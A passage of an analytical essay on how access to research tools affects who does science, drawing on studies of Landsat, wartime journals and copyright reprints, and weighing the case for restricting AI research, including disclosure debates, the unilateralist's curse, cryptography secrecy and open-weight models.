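Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, matched about 24,000 Landsat publications by more than 34,000 authors to almost 3,000 places. The price of images had changed for everyone at once, so they compared areas that had many good images by 1985 with areas where clouds and technical faults had left far fewer. Cheaper images should matter most where there were many to buy.

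Publications about the well-covered areas roughly tripled relative to the rest, and highly cited publications rose sixfold, though from an average of only about one a year for every 500 areas. The rise in highly cited work is still evidence against the worry that cheap data would mainly attract weak projects. Landsat publications also grew faster than a sample of more than 50,000 other papers in the earth and environmental sciences.

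Most of the growth came from scientists with fewer resources. Publications from universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world rose more than those from the top 50, and authors in lower-income countries gained more than authors in rich ones. Many researchers in South America, Africa, Eastern Europe and the Middle East published work using Landsat data for the first time.

There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. A university ranked 150th in the world is not poor. When comparing countries, Nagaraj and colleagues classified each joint paper by the lowest country income group among its authors, so a paper written mostly in California could count towards a poorer country. Science in China and several other countries was also growing quickly in those years. The main result holds without the Chinese areas, but it concerns which places people studied more than who studied them.

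The newcomers did study different places. Publications by people who had not used Landsat in its commercial years covered 3,982 places that nobody had studied with it before, compared with 1,965 for publications with an experienced user among the authors. Newcomers published more, but each of their publications was still 15 per cent more likely to cover a new place. They also tended to work closer to home. Outside the United States, newly studied places were on average 3,196 kilometres from their authors, and the average would have been 5,799 kilometres if experienced users had studied the same places.

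Newcomers also brought new topics. Their abstracts contained an average of 2.49 words that had not appeared in the earlier Landsat literature, compared with 1.73 for experienced users. Many of the new words were related, such as "snail", "infection" and "schistosomiasis", a parasitic disease. These came from research on a freshwater snail that spreads the disease in China. Western users of Landsat might well have ignored this subject.

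This is some of the best evidence for the common belief that a wider range of researchers will ask a wider range of questions. It is weaker than the evidence on the number of papers, because Nagaraj and colleagues call their diversity estimates descriptive, not causal. It also concerns where researchers live, so a gate that changed the share of women at American universities might affect topics differently, or not at all.

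### Science during the First World War

Losing access may not simply reverse the effects of gaining it. Before 1914, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500 days. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) calculated these delays in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* from the stamps librarians put on each issue. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, scientists in the Allied countries organised a boycott of colleagues from Germany and its wartime allies that lasted until 1926.

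The share of citations that went to recent research from enemy countries fell by about 85 per cent. Most scientists had probably not seen this work. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism, citations to enemy research from before the war would probably have fallen disproportionately too, but they did not.

To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had depended on foreign research to different degrees. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on leading research from the other side, while American biologists had relied mostly on work done at home. The estimates imply that the biochemists published about 30 per cent fewer papers in top journals after 1914 than if they had kept pace with the biologists.

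War disrupts science in many ways, so this could have had other causes. Iaria and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a whole field on one side of the war, and for the number of deaths in each country. They also read more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at an unusual rate. The result held when they left out chemists, whom governments had recruited to develop weapons.

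Access to the very best research mattered most. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of foreign papers, ranked by later citations, as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. In fields like American biochemistry, the estimated fall in a scientist's chance of publishing work worthy of a Nobel nomination was as large as the original chance. This estimate depends on a small number of people, because there was only about one such paper per thousand scientists a year.

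Scientists with above-median output before the war lost five to 15 times as many papers as those below the median. On the face of it, cutting off access reduced inequality.

Whether the gap between stronger and weaker scientists narrowed depends on how it is measured. Suppose a productive scientist falls from ten papers to seven and a less productive one from two to one. The gap shrinks from eight papers to six, but the first now publishes seven times as much as the second instead of five times. The weaker scientists in the study did lose more relative to their pre-war output. But when Iaria and colleagues measured the losses against average output between 1905 and 1930, the stronger scientists lost more in relative as well as absolute terms.

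Both groups were university scientists who had lost access, so the study compares strong outsiders with weak ones but doesn't compare either group with people who could still read everything. Restricting access could narrow the differences among the people it excludes while widening the gap between them and insiders.

### Reprints of German books

A quarter of a century later, a war opened access instead, when the US government seized German-owned copyrights in 1942 and began to license American publishers to reprint German science books. The original books cost $43 on average, which Biasi and Moser equate to $1,360 in 2016, using the wages of unskilled workers. The reprints cost about 25 per cent less.

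Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, asked whether scientists used German books more after the United States seized their copyrights. They studied 283 chemistry and mathematics titles, according to the NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018). Citations to these books rose 80 per cent more in English-language work than in work in other languages. But English-language science was growing anyway, so Biasi and Moser made the same comparison for Swiss books, whose copyrights the United States had not seized because Switzerland was neutral, and subtracted the Swiss difference from the German one.

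Citations to the reprinted books rose by 67 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021). That is 0.202 more citations per book per year, or about one extra citation every five years. The war had probably also made the German originals hard to import, so some of the gain may have come from having the books at all and not from the lower price.

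Less affluent institutions benefited. The reprints spread to a varied set of American libraries, while comparable Swiss books remained concentrated at two wealthy universities, Yale and Chicago. Scientists within 25 miles of a library that held a reprint increased their citations more than those farther away, and new mathematics doctorates also rose more near these libraries. Libraries did not choose their books at random, so this pattern could partly reflect where research was already growing. However, citations near these libraries and farther away had followed similar trends before 1942.

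Mathematicians gained more from lower prices than chemists did. Biasi and Moser (2018), summarising an earlier version of the research, report that a 10 per cent fall in price was associated with an increase in citations 88 per cent larger in mathematics than in chemistry. They had predicted a difference because a mathematician needs little more than pen and paper to use a new result, while a chemist needs a laboratory. Of the findings from other sciences, this is the most relevant to whether access to AI methods is worth much to people without compute.

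### When access helps the strong

In 1866 Italy suppressed its religious orders and moved their manuscripts to local public libraries. Buonanno, Cinnirella and colleagues found that towns that received the collections went on to produce more patents, but the effect came from libraries that already existed before the transfer. Towns with a working library could apparently make better use of the collections than towns that had to set one up.

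Free access to satellite images has had a similar limitation. Landsat images became free online in 2008, and downloads rose substantially, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*. But *Challenges in using satellite data for non-remote sensing specialists* (Gaddipati, Borowitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that people outside remote sensing still have significant difficulty using satellite data. Nagaraj and colleagues also cite life sciences research in which access alone was not always enough to produce publications, because experience and resources mattered too.

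Who gains most from wider access seems to depend on what had kept people out. Rich departments could pay for Landsat images before 1995, so a lower price mainly helped departments that couldn't. In 1917 even Harvard could not get the latest German journals on time, and its scientists had a lot of research that could suffer. When people lack skill or equipment, removing a fee does little for them, and most of the benefit goes to those who already had both.

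When only rich laboratories can afford an AI model, the restriction resembles the Landsat case. Vetted access does too, if well-known institutions pass the check more easily. The June directive that took Fable 5 away from every customer was more like the wartime loss of journals, and strong research groups outside Anthropic may have lost the most work.

### Would people still create?

If everyone may use an invention cheaply, its inventor earns less from it and may not invent again. Murray and colleagues' theoretical model includes this effect, but also the greater chance that an open idea reaches someone who can develop it. Suppose later work would earn $100, of which the inventor would keep $60. If the inventor has a 50 per cent chance of finding someone to do that work, the expected return is $30. If openness cuts the inventor's share to $40 but raises the chance to 80 per cent, the expected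 return is $32. With other numbers openness could reduce the return, so theory alone can't show whether inventors gain or lose from it.

The published version of the study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016), found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This result is useful because a simple theory of patents predicts a fall. But the agreements eased the terms only for academics, many of whom would have made mice anyway to study them, and DuPont and Harvard had invented the underlying methods years before. The number of new mice therefore can't show whether a company would pay to develop another tool like Cre-lox if it expected to have to share it.

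The other cases provide even less evidence about incentives, because the satellites were already flying and German publishers had already produced the books. Biasi and Moser accept that a basic level of copyright can encourage people to create. Openness also had a small drawback in the Landsat programme, whose private operator had spent heavily on marketing that made the images better known. Nagaraj and colleagues considered whether less marketing and training might reduce the number of publications after 1995, but the number rose.

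A company that had to publish a frontier model's weights immediately might spend much less on the next model, or it might recover the money in other ways, as companies that release open-weight models hope to. The finding that researchers kept making mice doesn't help much in predicting which would happen. It applies better to universities, where people work mostly for publications and reputation.

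### Using a model and training one

The four studies apply best to research that uses a model someone else has trained. A biologist who pays a company per query doesn't need large machines, because the company supplies the computing. A language researcher can study a small open-weight model on a few GPUs. Research on BERT grew after Google released its weights, much as research on the mice grew after the agreements. But the BERT increase has no comparison group, and interest in language models was rising quickly anyway.

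A published method for training a frontier model is of little direct use without the computing power to run it, just as a chemistry book is of little direct use in a town without a laboratory. It can still help a university group that wants to try the idea at a smaller scale, and it helps rival companies a great deal. If companies published all their training methods, other large companies would probably benefit first, which would reduce the concentration of power at the very top but do much less for universities.

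Outsiders in AI also have better substitutes. Landsat had no competitors until the early 1990s, and a scientist who wanted a particular mouse might have had to spend 18 months making one. A researcher whom Fable refuses can ask Opus, or download a model a few months behind the best. One restriction on one model should therefore hold outsiders back much less than the mouse and Landsat estimates suggest.

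The wartime study seems to contradict this, since scientists who lost the top 1 per cent of papers suffered much more than those who lost merely good ones. But the second-best model can do most of what the best one does, while a scientist who can't read the best paper won't find its idea in the second-best one. The wartime result is thus more relevant to the methods that companies keep secret, such as those in the papers Google DeepMind reportedly held back for six months. It is an imperfect guide even to these, because scientists in 1917 had lost their conferences and correspondents as well as their journals, and the study can't isolate the harm caused by delayed reading.

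Timing weakens the comparison further. Scientists first borrowed the German reprints around 1946, four years after the programme began, and first loans peaked around 1955. The benefits of opening access to the mice were still growing five years later. Mice and theorems stay useful that long, but a language model may be obsolete within a year. Releasing one model late, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, probably brings less benefit than these studies suggest. A lasting policy that researchers can plan around should bring more.

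Given those limits, two findings are still well supported. People outside the original group use a research tool when they can get it, and they take it in directions that the insiders had not. The finding that poorer institutions gain most is less secure, because it applies only where a fee or a refusal was their main obstacle. A fee or a refusal is the main obstacle to many uses of AI models, but not to training the largest ones.

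All four studies count papers, citations or patents, and none subtracts any harm the research did. This hardly matters for satellite images and mathematics books, but it would matter for an AI model that can help people break into computers or design a virus. The main benefit of opening access to the mice and the Landsat images was that it brought in new users with new purposes. Opening access to a dangerous model would also bring in some of the people its developers most wanted to keep out.

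## What is the case for restricting research, and does it answer the inequality objection?

Most people who want to restrict AI research accept open science in general, but argue that some results help people who want to do harm more than people trying to prevent it, and that nobody can take back a result once it is public. They add that careful researchers who each decide alone will release too much, and that a close race between laboratories leaves no time for safety work. Someone who holds these views can agree that newcomers do original and useful research and still want to keep some of them out.

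### What attackers gain and what defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain when publishing a dangerous result makes misuse more likely. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and whether they have the skill and equipment to use it. They ask the same about defenders. They also ask how many more people would work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

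Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should decide whether to publish as if choosing for the whole field. They reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, since every group could use it at once.

Disclosure usually works well for software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every building. Disclosure helps even less in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

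Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was more like the locks. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more to help misuse than to prevent it "in a significant fraction of cases". They didn't consider any other benefit of publishing, such as economic growth or better science, so a result that fails their test can still be worth publishing.

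The danger companies now mention most is hacking. It targets software, the field where disclosure has worked best, but a patch protects only those who install it. More than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Publishing a model that finds flaws also differs from publishing a flaw, because defenders can fix each flaw the model finds but can't remove its ability to find more.

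According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have discovered it themselves. Experts gain most from the scientific insight, less capable people from the code, and people who cannot afford to train a model from the weights. This is a problem for anyone who cares about both safety and inequality, because a doctoral student with four GPUs fits the description as well as a moderately competent criminal does. A government's hackers may need no help, and a complete amateur may be unable to use what is published. Withholding the weights therefore works best against attackers with about the same means as an ordinary outsider, and it also stops those outsiders unless a gatekeeper can tell them apart from the attackers.

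### When the most optimistic group decides

A field can release too much even if everyone in it is careful and well-meaning, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten groups have each found the same harmful result, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold it back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. That leaves a chance of about 65 per cent that at least one group releases it, which is enough to make it public. With N groups and an error rate of p, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

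| Groups able to publish | Chance of release if each decides alone | Chance of release if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% |
| 20 | 88% | Less than 0.001% |

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They suggest that groups in this position should share their reasoning, or hold a vote and abide by it. If the groups can't communicate, each should assume it is probably the most optimistic and require a higher estimate of the benefit before going ahead. In one version of their model, a single group should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but with four groups, each should go ahead only if its estimate is more than one standard deviation above zero.

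The calculation depends heavily on the groups making mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same evidence and advisers, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of release would be 10 per cent however many groups there were. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, since they read the same papers but run their own tests.

Voting can also suppress good results, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the result is harmless and useful, and each group has a 60 per cent chance of recognising this. If the groups decide alone, at least one will almost certainly publish it. If six of the ten must agree, they will suppress it 37 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimous consent reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic group then decides. If each group wrongly objects to a good result 10 per cent of the time, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one blocks it.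 Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, builds on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past scholars deferred too much to authority, whereas modern scientists win prizes for being first. The case for deferring to others seems strongest where a mistake would be both very large and permanent, as with another of their examples, Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia in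 1859.

Whoever organises such a vote must decide who can take part. If only those able to publish can vote, insiders decide for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues say it might be morally better to include everyone the decision affects. They also point out that a vote among capable groups may be biased towards release, because groups that thought the research was a bad idea never acquired the ability to do it.

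### Openness and the race

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), looks further ahead, to AI much more intelligent than people. He separates two problems. The control problem is how to make such a system do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

Open publication gives every developer the same algorithms, which shrinks the leader's advantage. Suppose a nearly finished system needs another six months of safety work. A developer a year ahead can do the work and keep its lead, but one a month ahead would lose it to somebody less careful. The same goes for any safety measure that makes a system slower. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will skip the work, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

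Bostrom agrees with much of what critics of gatekeeping say about the political problem. He argues that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Complete secrecy favours big organisations because each organisation must make every discovery itself. A group with twice the staff would then have more than twice the chance of winning, whereas its chance might only double if ideas were shared. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reports disagreement among AI safety researchers and says many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating power over advanced AI.

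But Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, compute matters more, and compute goes to those who already have money and power. Openness could therefore shift influence from a lucky laboratory to the richest companies and governments, a possibility that critics of gatekeeping seldom discuss.

Bostrom still thinks developers should be open about their safety techniques, goals and governance, and should let outsiders work on safety where this wouldn't reveal too much else. For science and code, he considers starting open and closing later, when the danger is greater. He acknowledges that a laboratory free to close whenever it likes has made no real commitment to share. OpenAI was founded partly to spread AI widely, but by 2020 it was withholding GPT-3's weights.

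### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

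That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the teams' conclusions without the methods or the mutations, though it couldn't compel them to. The journals held the papers while officials considered how to give the details to scientists who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 found no practical way to do this quickly and favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board read revised versions and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publication. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

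Flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had also agreed in January to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

Fouchier's team had started with a virus from Indonesia, where more people had died of H5N1 than in any other country. In 2007 the Indonesian government had stopped sharing samples, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Anyone monitoring the virus there had good reason to want the list of mutations. If the board's first recommendation had stood, Indonesian scientists might have had to apply to foreigners for results obtained from their own country's virus.

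### Cryptography from 1977 to 1989

The US government had already tried to restrict research in cryptography, a field it had long had almost to itself. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. In July 1977, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wrote to the professional society IEEE to warn that its cryptography conferences might break arms export law.

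Hellman went ahead with his talks that October. On the advice of Stanford's lawyer, he also presented the work of two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, because a long court case could have ruined a young researcher's career. Even the threat of a restriction affected the students differently from Hellman, who had tenure.

In 1978 the US government put secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from a professor in Milwaukee, and withdrew both after protests. Justice Department lawyers advised that year that requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. From 1981 the NSA relied on researchers voluntarily sending it their papers before publication. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a cipher design by Merkle, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. One person's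 disagreement was enough to defeat the request, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

Open research in cryptography later made online shopping and banking possible. British government mathematicians had invented public-key cryptography a few years before American researchers published it, but their agency kept the work secret until 1997, so it benefited no one outside the agency.

In both disputes the researchers wanted to publish, and the government had trouble stopping them. With AI, a company can own both the result and the model that produced it, so it can keep them secret without a court order or a journal's cooperation. The outcomes in 2012 and the 1980s are therefore poor evidence that AI secrets will come out as quickly.

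### The announcement of 5 December 2026

The latest dispute among cryptographers began when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and went to the US government themselves. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had done so promptly and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers.

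The government had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged a faster move to those standards. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the companies and officials coordinated their statements. Johnson read the joint statement as a strong hint that no disaster was imminent (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026).

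Only four months earlier, Anthropic had published the details of attacks on cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how a model had helped to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and had improved an attack on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use.

Shevlane and Dafoe's test explains the difference well. Nobody had to replace anything because of the July attacks, and designers could learn from them at once. The December weaknesses are in the mathematics of systems that people depend on, so those systems have to be replaced, which can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years replacing their own, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The case for withholding the methods until others have caught up is about as strong as any case for withholding research.

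Even so, powerful institutions learned of the problem before others did. The two companies and the US government knew first. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A bank or ministry in a poor country apparently found out when the general public did, and may also need longer to replace its systems.

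### Does misuse hurt poor people most?

Defenders of restrictions can answer the inequality objection by arguing that misuse of AI would hurt the poor more than the rich. A rich hospital that loses its computers to an attack can pay specialists to restore them, while a poor one may have to turn patients away. An engineered virus would do more harm in a country with few doctors than in one with many. If so, a restriction that prevents such attacks helps the poor even if it holds back their researchers.

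This is plausible, but it needs evidence about where the losses would fall. The August warning about hospitals and water plants gives no detail about which hospitals or communities are at risk. Criminals often prefer victims who can pay. An attack on banks might cost rich countries more money, although a smaller loss can do more harm to a poorer person.

The argument also assumes the protection reaches the people it is meant to help. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos-class models in April, the selected partners used them to repair software. Repairs to a widely used program protect everyone who installs the update, including a clinic in Kenya. But they don't fix software that only the clinic uses, and the clinic had no access to the models to check that software itself.

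Even if the poor suffer most, restricting access still widens the gap in research capacity. Defenders of restriction would have to argue that the wider gap is worth it. That is a reasonable position, and many poor people might agree with it, but so far companies and the US government have made the decision without asking them.

### Delays that end and delays that don't

Defenders also say they usually want to delay access, which does much less lasting damage than permanent exclusion. In the earlier illustration, the insiders' lead stopped growing after a single delay but kept growing under permanent exclusion. The bird flu papers came out in full about six months after the board first objected. Scientists in Indonesia then had the same text as scientists in Wisconsin, so little of the disadvantage can have remained.

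A delay is easier to trust if it ends on a set date or after an event that outsiders can see. Computer security researchers commonly give a software company a set period to fix a flaw before they publish it. Restrictions on AI models tend to be vaguer. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but would "initially" limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. "Initially" suggests a delay of unspecified length.

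Repeated delays can also come close to excluding outsiders. If each new model reaches them six months late, and the company already has the next one by then, outsiders never work with the current model, even though each restriction ends.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing the December methods. They could publish them once most of the internet has moved to the new standards, and outsiders could measure that progress. But if the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, spies may have recorded years of encrypted messages that the methods would let them read, and replacing today's systems won't protect those messages. A long delay may be justified in that case, so outsiders would find it hard to tell a justified delay from exclusion.

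### Rules that also bind the leaders

Defenders argue that a rule that stops the leading laboratories as well as everyone else can't be a way to keep them ahead. Scientists have accepted such rules before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. The flu researchers' pause in 2012 also applied to the two teams that had caused the alarm.

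Most current restrictions on AI exempt the people who impose them. For example, Anthropic's limit on using Fable 5 to develop frontier models does not apply to its own researchers. The joint statement on cryptography goes a little further, because the two companies say they are adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks. They still know the attacks they have already found, though they have restricted access to them.

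The most detailed proposal to bind everyone comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. The treaty, which could last for decades, would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings.

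These limits would restrict the leading laboratories most. About 30 models had already used more than ten times the maximum by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so every frontier laboratory would have to stop training models of that size. The limits would hardly affect a typical academic. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and might manage half of that in practice, so someone with four of them would need to run them continuously for about two months to reach the level that requires approval. A well-funded university laboratory, which MIRI says has about 16, would reach that level in about two weeks, and a laboratory with more than 16 would be subject to inspection.

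The draft would therefore stop the leaders' advantage from compounding but preserve much of their existing advantage. People could keep using existing models, including the 30 or so that nobody else would now have permission to match. The draft also restricts research that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required", which might otherwise help outsiders catch up. *Article VIII*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, also restricts training methods optimised for consumer hardware. These restrictions make sense on MIRI's view of the danger, since superintelligence would be just as deadly if it took little compute to build. But they also restrict the methods most useful to people without money.

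Power would also become more concentrated, but in governments instead of companies. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement by unanimous consent. A university in Nairobi that wanted to train a model above the lower limit would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present race creates more. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

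A rule that applies to everyone is a better answer to the charge of favouritism than to the charge of inequality. The Asilomar moratorium was less open to either objection, partly because it was short and partly because it ended with conditions that other laboratories could meet.

### Who judges the danger

All these arguments need somebody to decide which results are dangerous. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued in *Science* against treating AI safety as a narrowly technical matter. They wanted researchers to study AI as part of the wider social systems it operates in, according to Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. They also called for attention to the values of "a diversity of stakeholders", according to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical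 Approach*. If they are right, a panel of machine learning engineers is badly placed to judge the danger alone. Its members may understand how a model could help someone make a virus but overlook how losing access to the model would affect a country.

There is some evidence that the experts work mostly among themselves. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety, which includes work on catastrophic risks, or AI ethics, which includes work on fairness. If the two fields were the same size and researchers chose co-authors at random, about half would. Five per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential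 risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

Co-authorship shows who works together, but not whether they think alike or come from similar backgrounds. Physicists also write mostly with other physicists, and few people think a reactor inspection needs a sociologist. But the danger of releasing a model depends on how people will behave, as Shevlane and Dafoe's example of the imitated voice shows, so judging that danger also requires knowledge of people.

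The unilateralist's curse gives a reason, apart from fairness, to want varied judges. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote corrects for individual bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. In the example of ten groups, a majority of independent voters would wrongly release the harmful result about one time in 7,000. If all ten shared the same blind spot, they would do so one time in ten. Ten like-minded judges would also make the same mistakes of excessive caution.

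### Checking a secret

Secrecy makes it harder to find out whether the judges were right. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains how outsiders can check attacks like those Anthropic published in July. The attack on HAWK ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovered the keys. The improvement on AES was subtler. A computer-checked proof can help verify such a result, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

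Nobody outside a small circle can do either with the December weaknesses. Britain's confirmation is a real check because its agency did not make the discovery, but Britain is a close ally that the US government chose to brief. Independent cryptographers cannot tell whether the companies have overstated the problem or missed a simpler version of the attack that would make it more urgent.

Bostrom gives a reason to expect the more dangerous kind of mistake. Developers get constant feedback on what their systems can do but much less on whether they are safe, so wishful thinking about safety lasts longer. Outsiders who don't share the developers' hopes are more likely to notice it. The same reasoning applies when a company judges that a result is too dangerous to share, except that its commercial interest may then push it towards caution.

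Outsiders can partly check some secret research. A company that claims it can break a cipher could ask independent cryptographers to encrypt messages with that cipher, then return the messages decoded. The cryptographers would learn that the attack works without learning how. They would also learn which cipher was weak, which may be more than Anthropic, OpenAI and the government want to reveal. A company could not use this test to demonstrate an attack that is still too slow to carry out.

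## Which measures would widen participation?

People can accept that a few results should stay secret, such as an attack on a cipher that banks still use, and still want more people to take part in the rest of AI research. Governments, companies and researchers have tried or proposed four main ways to widen participation, each of which lowers a different barrier.

| Measure | Barrier it lowers | What it leaves in place |
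|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Needing permission to study or alter a model | The cost of training one, and usually secrecy about the data |
| Shared public computing | The price of compute | The time, skill and staff it takes to apply |
| Vetted access | Filters that block work on risky subjects | Someone else's decision about whom to admit |
| Weaker gatekeeping in publication | Rejection by reviewers or moderators | Readers' limited attention |

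### Open-weight models

Fable 5 was switched off overnight in June, which cannot happen to a model that researchers have downloaded. They can also look inside a downloaded model and alter it. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept these benefits but argue that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, because developers need more than a model.

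Someone with a model's weights can change the model but can't rebuild it without the training data, which companies seldom release, whereas a programmer with a laptop can read, change and rebuild ordinary open-source software. Training also takes a lot of human labour, much of it badly paid, to label examples and rate answers. The main software frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are free, but they came from Meta and Google, and those companies can easily absorb the work outsiders build with them. Anyone who wants to train a large model, or run one for many customers, must also pay for chips that a handful of companies make or rent out. Widder and colleagues say companies use the language of openness to argue for rules that suit them.

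Whatever their effect on concentrated power, open weights could do a lot for research capacity, as an experiment from early 2025 suggests. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) took an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba and trained it further on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost a few tens of dollars to rent. The resulting model beat o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI had released a few months earlier, by up to 27 per cent on competition mathematics.

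Yet large companies supplied everything expensive in that experiment. Alibaba had trained the model, and Google's Gemini had generated the worked solutions. The experiment shows that a cheap project can succeed, but several of the researchers were at Stanford, so it isn't evidence that people at poorer universities get to do such projects.

Secrecy about training data can also make research results hard to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for two other families of models. The researchers suspected that the training had brought out habits Qwen already had, but they had no access to Alibaba's training data to check. Anyone who had tested a new training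 method only on Qwen might have credited the method with an improvement that almost any training would have produced.

The best open-weight models are also too big for most academic machines. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while a machine with four 80-gigabyte GPUs has 320. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it would still need about 500. A researcher with typical equipment can rent a bigger machine or study a smaller model instead, so the compute divide limits even the use of free models.

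### Chinese models in America

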